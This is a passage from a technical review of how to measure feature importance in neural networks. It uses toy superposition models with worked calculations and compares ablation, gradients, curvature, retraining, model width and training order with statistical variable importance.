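For an input with x_1 = 0.8 and x_2 = 0.5, h is 0.3. Both readouts are wrong by 0.5, so the loss is 1 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.275. Raising h would improve readout 1, and the slope of the loss with respect to h is −2 × 1 × 0.5 = −1. Removing feature 2 raises h by 0.5, so the first-order estimate is that the loss falls by 0.5. The loss actually falls by 0.25, to 0.025.

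In general, the slope is −2I_1 x_2 when feature 1 is stronger and 2I_2 x_1 when feature 2 is stronger. Multiplying by the change in h and averaging gives these estimates:

feature 1: p² (I_1/4 − I_2/6) = 0.0023

feature 2: p² (I_2/4 − I_1/6) = −0.0014

The estimate for feature 2 is negative because it mostly measures the interference that feature 2 causes in the more important readout. The gradient reflects this harm but not the benefit of feature 2, which comes mainly from inputs where it fires alone. The estimate therefore implies that the network would do better without feature 2, but removing it nearly doubles the loss. Averaging absolute values avoids the negative sign but makes feature 2 look 72% as important as feature 1.

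The section on gradients showed that these averages vanish when training converges. They are not zero here because the weights 1 and −1 are only close to the best ones. Writing feature 1 into h slightly more strongly, and feature 2 slightly less strongly, would lower the loss. In a network with separate weights for writing and reading, training would make these adjustments until both averages were exactly zero. The values 0.0023 and −0.0014 therefore indicate how training would change the weights, not how much the features matter.

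#### Where the second-order estimate fails

The second-order estimate is exact on every input where removing the feature does not change the sign of h. In the example with strengths of 0.8 and 0.5, removing feature 2 raises h from 0.3 to 0.8. The second-order term adds 0.25 to the first-order estimate of −0.5, which gives the correct change of −0.25.

Removing feature 1 instead moves h from 0.3 to −0.5. The loss rises from 0.275 to 0.64, an increase of 0.365, but the estimate is 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. The estimate is too high because the formula assumes that readout 1 keeps responding to h in the same way. That would give a readout of −0.5, but the ReLU outputs zero when h is negative.

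These overestimates occur whenever both features fire and the stronger one is removed. They add 0.0034 to the average for feature 1 and 0.0012 to the average for feature 2. The resulting ratio of 0.076 is closer to 0.1 than the ablation ratio of 0.048, but only because the overestimates happen to offset part of the effect of interference. Integrated gradients with enough steps would remove the overestimates and return the ablation effects, so a closer approximation to ablation can give a worse estimate of importance.

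### Recovering the importances from curvature

The second-order estimates combine the curvature with the feature's strength and the slope. The curvature alone can recover the importances, but only on the right inputs.

Half the second derivative of the loss is I_1 = 1 when h is positive, because a small change in h then affects only readout 1, and I_2 = 0.1 when h is negative. The two features have directions 1 and −1, but computing curvature along a direction multiplies by the direction twice, so the sign drops out. Both features therefore have the same curvature on any given input, and the same average curvature over any fixed set of inputs.

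The averages differ only if one uses different inputs for each feature:

| Inputs in the average | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs where h is not zero | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Inputs where the feature is active | 0.955 | 0.145 | 0.15 |
| Inputs where only that feature is active | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The second row is slightly off because, on 5% of the inputs where a feature is active, the other feature is also active and stronger, so the curvature reflects the other feature's importance. For features active on 1% of inputs, the ratio in this row would be 0.105.

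The first row leaves out the 81% of inputs where both features are off, because h is zero there, both ReLUs bend at that point, and the second derivative is undefined. Raising h by a small amount e adds I_1 e² to the loss, while lowering it by e adds I_2 e². Averaging the two coefficients gives 0.55 again, so including these inputs does not separate the features. But if we add a small amount of each feature in its own direction only, the increases in loss have the right ratio.

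Curvature is encouraging as a measure of importance because it is the only measure here that recovers the weights themselves from the intact network. But this requires inputs where one feature fires alone, and in the GPT-2 SAE described earlier, about 69 features are active on a typical token.

### When the network ignores a feature

If the importance of feature 2 drops from 0.1 to 0.01 and everything else stays the same, sharing the dimension gives a loss of 1.01 × 0.01/6 = 0.0017. Ignoring feature 2 and always predicting its mean gives a loss of 0.01 × 0.0308 = 0.0003. The best of the simple solutions is therefore to give feature 1 the whole dimension, so that h = x_1, and to set the bias of readout 2 to 0.05.

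Every measure returns zero for feature 2 in this network. Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution to h, which is already zero, and the gradient and curvature estimates multiply that zero by the slope and the curvature. An SAE or a probe can't find feature 2 either, because h contains no information about it. The measures would still return zero if the feature's importance were 0.001 or 0.0001, so they can't distinguish a feature that just missed being stored from one that is almost worthless.

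If a network did store feature 2 in the shared dimension, perhaps because training had stopped early, the feature's ablation effect would be 0.0003 − 0.0017 = −0.0014. In this example, the ablation effect is negative whenever I_2 is below about 0.053. Importance weights are never negative, so a feature with a negative ablation effect can still be useful for the task. The effect can be negative because storing the feature harms this network more through interference than it helps.

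A network can leave out a feature that is as important as the ones it stores. Guo and colleagues' smaller networks stored only some of their identical features, so the effect measured by ablation would be positive for the stored features and zero for the rest.

Guo and colleagues explain the split by comparing the loss from storing a feature with the loss from dropping it. The loss from dropping a feature is the same at any network width, but the loss from storing it comes from interference, which falls as the network gets wider. They predicted and experimentally confirmed that the width at which a network stores every feature grows in proportion to E ln(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. For 10,000 features, doubling E from 50 to 100 raises this width by a factor of about 1.7. The size of the network and the number of other active features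 can therefore affect whether a measure returns zero for a feature.

### Removing connections instead of features

Removing a whole feature mixes its benefit with the interference it causes. One can separate them by removing one connection at a time. The two-feature network has four connections from inputs to readouts, each with a strength of 1 or −1. With I_2 = 0.1 again, removing each has the following effect on the loss:

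| Connection removed | Strength | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 to readout 1 | 1 | 0.0317 |
| Feature 2 to readout 2 | 1 | 0.0032 |
| Feature 2 to readout 1 | −1 | −0.0017 |
| Feature 1 to readout 2 | −1 | −0.0002 |

The first two connections carry out the task, and removing either one raises the loss. The other two only cause interference, and removing either one lowers it. All four are equally strong, so their strengths do not show which ones are useful.

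The effects of the two useful connections are I_1 (p/3 − p²/6) and I_2 (p/3 − p²/6). Their ratio is exactly 0.1, the ratio of the importances. The effects of feature 2's two connections add up to the feature's ablation effect, 0.0032 − 0.0017 = 0.0015. Ablation gives the wrong ratio because it combines the effects of both connections from a feature. The effect of the connection to the feature's own readout depends on that feature's importance, but the effect of the second connection depends on the other feature's importance.

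This success depends on each feature having its own readout and its own error in the loss, which is not the case in a language model. The sign of the effect might still separate useful connections from interference in larger networks.

#### A toy study of interference weights

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats the network of Elhage and colleagues as a circuit meant to connect each input to its own output. The matrix WᵀW contains all the connections from inputs to outputs, with the intended ones on the diagonal and interference everywhere else.

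The researchers trained a network with 100 features, each active 2% of the time, and 20 hidden dimensions. Of its 10,000 connections, 100 belonged to the intended circuit. For each connection, they measured the change in loss after removing it. They also trained a second network from a different random start. The useful connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the strengths of the interference connections in one network were unrelated to those in the other. They stopped training early because the results then looked more like those from a real language model. After full training, the useful connections matched exactly between the two networks, but the interference connections still did not.

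In that network, the useful connections are also the strongest, so one could find them without measuring the loss. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder case, in which the network has to compute

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

with 128 inputs and 128 outputs but only 16 hidden dimensions. The matrix A is the true circuit. It consists of eight blocks of 16 features, with no connections between blocks and about 10% of the possible connections within each block. This makes about 205 true connections out of 16,384. Each has a random strength between 0 and 1, every entry of v is −0.1, and each input is active 30% of the time. In the trained network, useful and interfering connections overlapped in strength, as they do in language models.

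In their later study of a one-layer language model, Turner and colleagues summarize the finding by saying that a connection's effect on the loss predicts whether it belongs to the circuit the network was trained to implement. This fits the two-feature calculation, but the evidence in the 2025 study is mostly plots of the trained connections, colored by their effect on the loss. The one formal test *defined* a real connection as one whose removal raised the loss by more than 0.0001, so it could not show that this definition picks out the connections in A.

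In that test, Olah and colleagues instead checked whether quicker scores could stand in for the effect on the loss. They tried the strength of the connection, two measures of its average contribution to the output, and how often its input and output were active together. The scores looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they captured than by how many of the real connections they found. Presumably, most of the connections they missed had small effects. Olah and colleagues call the work very preliminary and ask readers to treat it like early results shared at a lab meeting.

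#### Checking against the true circuit

In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the harder network and compared scores with the true connections in A. They kept the weights into the hidden layer fixed at their initial values because this reproduced the original results most reliably.

Besides the quicker scores from the 2025 study, they tested a version of integrated gradients and two versions of their own method, which learns a ranking of the connections. At each training step, their method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-ranked connections, suppresses the rest, and adjusts the ranking to lower the resulting loss. All three methods did far better than the quicker scores at finding both the connections in A and those with large individual effects on the loss. The integrated gradients method was the best at recovering A.

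Arora and colleagues also object that removing connections one at a time ignores interactions between them. In the two-feature network, removing the connection from feature 2 to readout 1 by itself lowers the loss by 0.0017. If the connection from feature 1 to readout 1 is already gone, however, readout 1 is always zero, so removing the other connection changes nothing. The separate effects add up to an increase of 0.0300, but removing both connections raises the loss by 0.0317.

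To account for such interactions, Arora and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked connections, removed all the others together, and measured the loss as they varied the number kept. With some of the interference removed, the network had a lower loss than the intact one, as expected if many connections outside the true circuit were harmful. Even this test shows only which connections help the network perform its task, not how heavily the loss weights the output that each one serves.

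## Importance to the task and importance to one trained network

The measures described so far start from one trained network, so they can miss a feature that would be very useful but that the network doesn't use. Statisticians distinguish how much a fitted model relies on a variable from how much the variable could contribute to prediction. The same distinction applies to features inside a network, but a feature's potential contribution is much harder to measure than a variable's.

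### Two definitions

A feature's importance to a trained network is the rise in loss when the feature goes and the weights stay as they are. This is the ablation effect. Its importance to the task is a difference between two minimums:

(lowest achievable loss without feature i) − (lowest achievable loss)

Here the weights can adapt to the feature's removal. A variant measures how much the lowest achievable loss would fall if the network received the feature's exact value without using any dimensions to represent it. This is closer to what Elhage and colleagues meant when they described a feature's benefit as its potential to improve predictions.

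"Lowest achievable" also depends on which networks are considered. The table applies the definitions to feature 2 of the toy model in the previous section, where both features fire on 10% of inputs and feature 1 has an importance of 1. It uses the simple solutions from that section, and a network without access to feature 2 always outputs the feature's average.

| | Feature 2 stored (I_2 = 0.1) | Feature 2 ignored (I_2 = 0.01) |
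|---|---|---|
| Removed from the trained network | 0.00150 | 0 |
| Unavailable, best network with one dimension | 0.00125 | 0 |
| Unavailable, best network with two dimensions | 0.00308 | 0.00031 |
| Supplied perfectly, best network with one dimension | 0.00183 | 0.00031 |

If the network is limited to one dimension, the less important version of feature 2 has no importance to the task either, because the best such network ignores it. It becomes important only if the network has another dimension for it or is supplied with it directly. Supplying the more important version eliminates the entire loss of 0.00183, including the errors on feature 1, because feature 1 no longer has to share its dimension with feature 2.

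### Variable importance in statistics

Suppose that an outcome equals the temperature plus random noise, each with a variance of 1, and that two thermometers always agree. A model can predict the outcome from the first reading, the second or any weighted average of the two. All of these models have the same squared error of 1, so the data give no reason to prefer any of them.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much one model relies on a variable by replacing its values with values from unrelated cases. They divide the resulting loss by the original loss and call the ratio model reliance. If a model gives the first thermometer a weight of w, scrambling that reading adds 2w² to the squared error. The model's reliance on that thermometer is therefore 1 (no reliance) for w = 0, 1.5 for w = ½ and 3 for w = 1.

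Because equally good models can differ so much, Fisher and colleagues also computed the range of reliance across all models of a given type whose loss is close to a reference model's. In this example, the range is 1 to 3 for weights between 0 and 1. If the low end of the range is high, every good model of that type relies heavily on the variable. They used this range to study COMPAS, a proprietary program for predicting reoffending, which they could not inspect. They concluded that race, sex and variables that stand in for them were probably not the dominant factors in its scores. However, they had no general way to compute the range for neural networks.

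*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) instead defines a variable's importance as the predictive power that the best possible model loses when it cannot use the variable. Predictive power can be accuracy, the share of variance explained or another measure. Researchers estimate the importance by fitting flexible models with and without the variable. Unlike an ablation effect, the true importance cannot be negative, because the best possible model can ignore a variable that doesn't help.

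By this definition, each thermometer has zero importance, because the other can replace it. Excluding both reduces the share of variance explained from 50% to zero. Fisher and colleagues correctly object that comparing two fitted models does not measure how much either one relies on the variable. This is a problem only if the question is about a particular model.

#### True to the model or true to the data

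A similar disagreement arose over Shapley values for input variables. Computing them requires deciding what a model would predict if some of its inputs were unknown. The interventional approach fills in the unknown inputs with values chosen without regard to the known ones, while the observational approach uses values that are plausible given the known ones.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model does not use body mass index, so the interventional Shapley value of body mass index is zero. Its observational value is not zero, because body mass index is correlated with variables the model does use.

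Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice between interventional and observational values depends on the application. For a rejected loan applicant, the bank's actual model matters. When they changed applicants' data in the order given by the interventional values, the model's predicted risk of default fell much faster than when they used the observational values. For a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response, the particular model matters less. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, they identified more of the 40 with the observational values.

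Even measures that are true to the data can give different results. The observational Shapley value gives each thermometer half the credit, whichever one the model uses, while Williamson and colleagues' definition gives both zero.

#### Why scrambling without refitting can mislead

Scrambling one of two correlated variables produces combinations that never occur in the data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both pregnancy and gender, where scrambling pregnancy requires predictions for pregnant men. The model was not trained on such cases, so its errors on them reveal little about the importance of pregnancy.

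They simulated an outcome that depended on nine of ten variables. The first five had equal effects, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks gave these two correlated variables higher importance than the other three, and often higher than a variable whose true effect was 20% larger. Linear models, which extrapolate correctly in this case, ranked the variables in the right order.

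Fitting a new model without the variable avoids the impossible combinations, but a correlated variable then takes over part of the missing variable's role, an effect Hooker and Mentch call compensation. In a linear model, the measured importance depends only on the part of a variable that the others cannot predict. With a correlation of 0.9, this part is 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the variance, so refitting reduces the variable's importance by 81%. Hooker and Mentch recommend also removing correlated variables in pairs, since a single variable's score cannot show what the two contribute together.

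### Removing inputs and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, applied retraining to image classifiers. (The lead authors of this paper and the previous one are different Hookers.) Their test, ROAR, which stands for "remove and retrain", checks whether a method for ranking pixels by importance finds the ones that matter:

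1. Train a classifier and use the method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average color.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

They repeated the training five times for each method and each percentage of pixels. The more accuracy falls, the better the ranking.

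Removing pixels at random gave the clearest result. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, the classifier's accuracy was 76.7% on intact images. With 90% of the pixels removed, a classifier retrained on such images reached 63.5%, while the original classifier scored 0.5%. Most of the original classifier's drop in accuracy therefore came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from missing information.

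Simple gradients, integrated gradients and one other common method did no better than random rankings at finding pixels whose removal hurt a retrained classifier. These methods may still correctly identify the pixels that the original classifier uses. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained classifier is a different model, and that when inputs are redundant, removing an important one can leave accuracy unchanged until all of its substitutes are removed too. They therefore removed pixels at several percentages and looked for sudden drops in accuracy.

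Redundancy is a serious problem for comparing methods. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of the pixels from photographs of birds, choosing them without any information about the model. Retrained classifiers reached an accuracy of 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed a single random rectangle, because neighboring pixels can substitute for a scattered pixel but not for a whole missing region.

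A method can score well on ROAR by marking compact regions. When Song and colleagues blurred the importance maps of existing methods, the average score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring cannot add information about what a classifier uses, so a better score alone is not evidence of a better explanation.

### Why internal features are harder to withhold

A researcher can delete a pixel from every image before training, but can't delete a language model's internal feature this way, because the model computes it from the text. Suppose a researcher blocks the direction for "this passage is in French" at one layer and retrains the model. The French words are still in the text, so the model can represent the language in another direction or compute it again in a later layer. Removing French text from the training data would prevent this, but it would also change the task, because the average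 loss would no longer include French text.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, show how quickly a network can recover from losing neurons. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to label names of people, places and organizations. They then zeroed the weights of half its neurons, choosing those that responded most selectively to place names. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining for two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915, and other neurons, often in earlier layers, came to respond to place names.

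A similar model also recovered after losing a random half of its neurons, which did more damage than removing the half most selective for place names, so the recovery was not specific to those neurons. But the experiment shows that a network can regain a concept through further training after the neurons associated with it are deleted. If the loss hardly rises after retraining, the feature may have mattered little, or the network may have relearned it.

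The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Each feature would need its own training run, and each run would have to find a good solution. Otherwise, differences between runs could easily exceed the effect of one feature.

### Model width as an indirect test

Comparing networks of different widths doesn't require withholding anything. A narrow network has room for fewer features, so those it represents should tend to be the more valuable ones.

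The model of Scherlis and colleagues makes this prediction explicit. Take four features that each fire 5% of the time, with importances of 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.03. Solving the earlier capacity formula for networks with one, two and three dimensions gives these capacities:

| Dimensions | Importance 1 | Importance 0.3 | Importance 0.1 | Importance 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |
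| 2 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The least important feature appears last. But even the one-dimensional network represents three features whose importances differ by a factor of ten, so the capacity a feature receives is a better indicator of its importance than whether the feature is represented at all.

Firing rates complicate the test. As Guo and colleagues' networks got wider, the networks added equally important features roughly from most to least frequent. A feature that appears only in wide networks may therefore be rare rather than unimportant per occurrence. A feature can also be missing from a narrow network by chance, because the network may store only some of a set of identical features.

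There is some evidence that narrow language models drop features. Guo and colleagues cite Sarkar and Deka's finding that when narrow networks learned to imitate a larger language model, their loss would not fall below a certain level. Sarkar and Deka attribute this limit to features the networks had no room for.

#### Strong superposition

The test works less well if narrow networks represent the same features as wide ones, only with more interference. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy models on features with equal importances but different firing rates. With strong weight decay, the networks stored roughly as many features as they had dimensions, starting with the most frequent. With little weight decay, or with a term that encouraged longer columns, they stored nearly all the features in overlapping directions. So whether a network of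 a given width represents a feature can depend on a training setting, even with the same data and loss.

Elhage and colleagues suggested that one could infer features' importances from how the loss changes with model size, but whether this works depends on which features the network stores. If a network with m dimensions stores its m most frequent features perfectly and ignores the rest, its loss is proportional to the total firing rate of the ignored features. Adding one dimension then lowers the loss in proportion to the next feature's firing rate, so one can read the importance of each additional feature from the loss curve. If the network stores every feature, most of the loss comes from overlaps between them. Liu and colleagues found that the loss then fell roughly in proportion to 1/m for a wide range of firing-rate distributions, so one could not infer the importance of individual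 features from the curve.

Real language models look more like the second case. In four model families, Liu and colleagues found that the part of the loss that depends on width fell as 1/m^0.91, close to 1/m. Networks that leave some features out can produce the same curve if firing rates fall steeply enough, so Liu and colleagues also examined the output matrix, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. The rows overlapped about as much as the theory predicts.

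Shi and colleagues caution that this evidence treats tokens as features and concerns only the output matrix. It does not show that the internal layers of narrow models represent every feature that wide models do. If those layers do represent every feature, one should compare how cleanly models of each width represent a feature rather than whether they represent it. More frequent features overlapped less in the toy networks, so it might still be possible to rank features this way.

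### An experiment with four widths

In January 2025, a researcher described a test of this idea on four 8-layer transformers with widths of 128, 256, 512 and 768. The researcher trained an SAE with 24,768 features on the output of the sixth layer's MLP block in each model and defined a feature's importance as its maximum activation over a large dataset. For each feature in one model, the researcher found the feature in another model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

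Features with higher maximum activations had closer matches in the other models. Across the 12 ordered pairs of models, the correlation between importance and closeness of match ranged from 0.66 to 0.78. The wider models also appeared to store more features. They performed better than narrow ones even with the same number of features, which the researcher attributed to less interference.

The correlations are substantial, but they are weak evidence that narrow models keep the most important features. In the simplest version of that theory, a wide model represents everything a narrow one does, plus some less important features. Importance should then predict which of the wide model's features have a match in the narrow one. It should be much less useful in the other direction, because all of the narrow model's features should have matches. But the correlations were nearly the same in both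 directions, averaging 0.70 and 0.75.

A simpler explanation is that SAEs find strong, frequent features more reliably. The features that reappeared across Gerasimov and colleagues' training runs were stronger and more frequent, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that more frequent features are more likely to persist across SAEs of different sizes. The correlation could therefore appear even between two models of the same width, a comparison the experiment did not include.

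#### What maximum activation measures

Maximum activation also has no direct connection to the loss. A feature can contribute a lot to the activations in a way that later layers don't use, like feature A in the reconstruction error example. The maximum also depends on how often the feature is active. Suppose two features have the same exponential distribution of strengths when active, with an average of 1. If one is active on 1,000 tokens and the other on 1,000,000, their expected maximums are about 7.5 and 14.4. The more frequent feature looks almost twice as important, even though both are typically equally strong when active.

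How a network learns a feature can also affect how strongly it represents that feature. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes experiments in which several features had equal roles in a network's output. The networks represented a feature more strongly if it was simpler to compute or was introduced earlier in training. A high maximum activation may therefore mean that a feature was easy to learn.

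A better test would measure the effects of ablating features in the widest model and check whether, among features with similar firing rates, those with larger effects are more likely to have matches in narrower models. It would also need several models of each width to separate the effect of width from that of the random seed.

#### Features that only larger models can compute

A smaller model may lack a valuable feature because it cannot compute the feature, rather than because it has no room to store it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs that learn how long each feature tends to stay active across tokens. Across ten language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the typical persistence of features increased with model size (rank correlation 0.927), possibly because larger models are better at tracking information over long passages. These models differ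 in depth as well as width, so features found only in the larger ones are not necessarily the next most valuable ones that the smaller models had to leave out.

### Order of appearance during training

The evidence suggests that how early a feature appears in training depends at least as much on how hard it is to learn as on how much it reduces error, so the earliest features may not be the most important. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares versions of Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training, using a single SAE-like dictionary for several versions at once. Features that detect particular tokens came first. More abstract grammatical features, such as one for nouns formed from verbs, emerged later, even after accuracy on the grammar tasks had stopped improving.

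The study also estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's answers. Some of the simple early features weakened during training while grammatical features became stronger. A ranking by importance early in training would therefore have missed features that the final model relied on.

The date when a capability appears in the model's answers is even less reliable. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, point out that these answers depend on the output matrix, which is still changing during training. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B gave "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When they combined the same activation with the output matrix from the end of training, "are" had the higher probability. The activation already contained the information, but the output matrix at step 1,000 did not yet use it.

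He and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in the learning rate of the output matrix. A higher rate made the models express the information in their activations sooner but hardly changed the final loss. Because a capability can appear at different times in two training runs that reach almost the same loss, appearing earlier is weak evidence that a capability is worth more.

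## Is any measured quantity the toy importance weight?

Nobody has yet measured a feature's importance weight in a language model. Ablation effects come closest, and in simple toy models they usually rank features correctly. But an ablation effect is proportional to the importance weight only under several assumptions, and real networks violate most of them to some degree.

### Proposed answers

*Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)* introduces Callum McDougall's programming exercises on toy models and SAEs. The SAE exercises set every importance to 1, and a reader asked how importance might work in a real model. McDougall replied that importance represents how much a feature lowers the loss when it is present, which can be independent of how often the feature is present. For language models, McDougall described importance as the "average amount that this feature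 reduces cross entropy loss".

The first description is the per-occurrence effect, and the second is the per-token effect if the average includes all tokens. The per-occurrence effect is closer to the toy weight I_i. It equals I_i/3 for a toy feature with its own dimension.

McDougall gave two examples from a public SAE. One feature is active on code for the Django web framework and strongly promotes the token "django". It is rarely active, but it lowers the loss a lot when it is, because the token it promotes is usually correct. The other feature often promotes the wrong token, perhaps because other features offset its effect.

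The reader then suggested summing the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations over a few batches of text, and McDougall agreed. In a fully trained network, this sum is often close to zero. If the network has a trainable bias added to h, the sum is the gradient with respect to that bias, which training drives to zero.

The reader had already tried IA3, a fine-tuning method that multiplies each activation by a learned number, and took this number as the activation's importance. Accuracy rose by only 1–2%. The small gain is less surprising than the reader thought, because the best multiplier does not depend on importance. In the earlier example of a neuron with a loss of 3 + 0.02(1 − c)², the best multiplier c is 1. If the coefficient were 2 instead of 0.02, the neuron would matter a hundred times as much, but the best multiplier would still be 1.

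McDougall also mentioned the derivative of the loss with respect to a feature's capacity, from Scherlis and colleagues. This derivative is the marginal value, which is equal for all features that share dimensions.

### Whether a rough ordering is enough

The best argument for using ablation effects is that the theory may not need exact weights. Scherlis and colleagues found that their model and Elhage and colleagues' model make the same three qualitative predictions, despite having different losses and activation functions. A feature much more important than the rest gets its own dimension, one much less important gets none, and those in between share dimensions if they are rare enough. If importances in language vary by many orders of magnitude, a measure that is off by a factor of two would still put most features in the right group.

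As a check, the table applies the capacity formula of Scherlis and colleagues to four features that each fire 5% of the time in a network with two dimensions.

| Importances | Capacities |
|---|---|
| 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.03 | 1, 0.76, 0.21, 0.02 |
| 1, 0.09, 0.01, 0.0009 | 1, 0.95, 0.05, 0 |
| 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.60, 0.53, 0.47, 0.40 |

The top row contains the assumed true importances, and the middle row contains their squares. Removing a well-stored feature in this model raises the loss in proportion to the square of its importance, so someone who mistook ablation effects for importances would enter roughly the values in the middle row. The capacities predicted from those values are off by up to 0.19, but the overall pattern is right.

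The bottom row has the same order as the top row, but all four of its features share dimensions. So the order alone does not determine which features share dimensions. The theory also requires approximate ratios, which are harder to defend.

### Five premises

A measured quantity can stand in for the importance weight if all of the following are true:

1. The units that researchers measure are the features in the theory.
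2. The loss splits into one term per feature.
3. Each feature has the same weight in every context.
4. Researchers can separate the weight from the feature's firing rate and strength.
5. The task determines the weight, regardless of what the network has learned.

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues satisfies all five by construction. A language model might not satisfy any of them.

### Measured units and true features

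Elhage and colleagues tentatively defined a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. An SAE feature need not correspond to such a property. If an SAE splits one feature into ten, it also divides that feature's per-token effect among the ten.

Tests on artificial data with known features have given very different results. Shi and colleagues describe one in which an SAE explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 true directions. Recovery was almost complete in another test that generated the data and matched the directions differently.

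A convincing description of a feature is also weak evidence that the network has it. Shi and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which people found a pattern in the top examples for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions.

Even an SAE feature with the right direction can give the wrong importance. In another test on artificial data, some SAE features closely matched a true feature's direction but stayed off whenever the true feature was present. Removing such an SAE feature changes nothing on those inputs, so its measured importance there is zero, however much the true feature matters.

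Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing the properties in advance. One group did this for GPT-2 on the task of naming the recipient in a sentence, using attributes that earlier work had identified. For each value of an attribute, they computed a direction by taking the average activation on prompts with that value and subtracting the overall average. Rebuilding the activations from these directions preserved the model's behavior on the task, and removing the directions disrupted it. Ablating such a direction measures the importance of a known property, but this method can't measure properties that the researchers didn't include.

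A defender of SAEs can also restrict the claim to features that reappear across training runs. This is sensible, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing these stable features raised the loss much more than removing unstable ones. But it leaves the rest of the network's features, and everything in the SAE's error term, without an importance weight.

### One loss term per feature

Curvature comes closest to splitting a language model's loss into one term per feature. But it also produces cross terms between features, and these cannot all be zero when there are more features than dimensions.

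The quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues suggests a reply. That network also has a single output to which all features contribute, yet its average loss splits exactly into one term per feature. If n_i is the squared length of feature i's column of weights and C_i is its capacity, then

L = Σ_i [ (k − 1)(n_i − v_i)² − 2n_i² + 2n_i²/C_i ]

The interference remains, but the capacities account for all of it. If a feature with an importance of 1 has n_i = 1 and its own dimension, its term is 0. With the same importance and n_i but a capacity of only ½, its term is −2 + 4 = 2.

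So a loss can split into one term per feature even when the features share an output. However, this requires independent features with the same distribution of strengths, and the terms still affect each other because the capacities draw on a fixed number of dimensions. The importance v_i is also a target for n_i here, not a multiplier on an error. No one has derived a similar formula for the loss of a language model.

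### The same weight in every context

In a language model, a feature can matter a lot in one passage and hardly at all in another. *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition*, a write-up of an AI safety course project, describes an experiment on what happens when importance varies like this.

The networks had 20 features and 10 dimensions. Each input had a random label, "comedy" or "tragedy". The loss counted only errors on features 1 to 10 for comedies and only errors on features 11 to 20 for tragedies. The features were independent of the label, and the networks did not receive the label as input.

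Comedy and tragedy features overlapped as readily within a group as between groups. The author had expected comedy features to share dimensions with tragedy features, because errors on the two groups never counted at the same time. The networks stored about 16 to 18 of the 20 features and mostly dropped those with low average importance. Networks trained with fixed importances and no labels gave similar results. The author trained each kind of network from three random starts.

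A short calculation explains why. Let c be the label and e_i the error on feature i. The label is independent of the input, and the error depends only on the input, so

average of I_i(c) e_i² = (average of I_i) × (average of e_i²)

Training therefore minimizes the same loss as it would if the weight were fixed at its average. Intuitively, a tragedy feature still fires on comedies, where it interferes with any comedy feature that shares its dimension.

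The author then set the features themselves, rather than their importances, to zero in the wrong context. The networks now stored all 20 features, and features overlapped only with those in the other group.

The averaging argument justifies using one weight per feature only when importance is independent of the network's errors. In real text, a model can often tell a comedy from a tragedy, so it can be more accurate where accuracy matters. Suppose comedies and tragedies are equally common, and a feature for repetition has a weight of 1 in comedies and 0 in tragedies. If the average squared error is 0.01 in comedies and 0.03 in tragedies, the average loss is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Multiplying the average weight by the average squared error gives 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, twice the true value.

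A defender can restore a constant weight by using narrower features. For example, "repetition in a comedy" has a weight of 1 whenever it is active. The experiment suggests that such features are easier to store because they never occur with features specific to tragedies. The author suggests that real models may represent features this way if they can identify the context.

However, this reply assigns the weight to "repetition in a comedy", while the researcher may have measured a feature for repetition in general. It is also unclear how finely to divide features, because importance can vary with the topic or the sentence as well as the genre. The ablation effect and the curvature, averaged over a body of text, are the closest available measures of the toy weight. They are most likely to behave like a fixed weight when all the text is of one kind.

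### Importance, firing rate and strength

For a toy feature with its own dimension, the per-token ablation effect equals the importance weight times the feature's firing rate times its mean squared strength when active. Recovering the weight therefore requires estimates of the other two factors.

#### Early estimates of sparsity

In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) made an early attempt to measure how sparse real activations are. They used sparse coding, which, like an SAE, describes each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, but finds each direction's strength by optimization instead of with an encoder.

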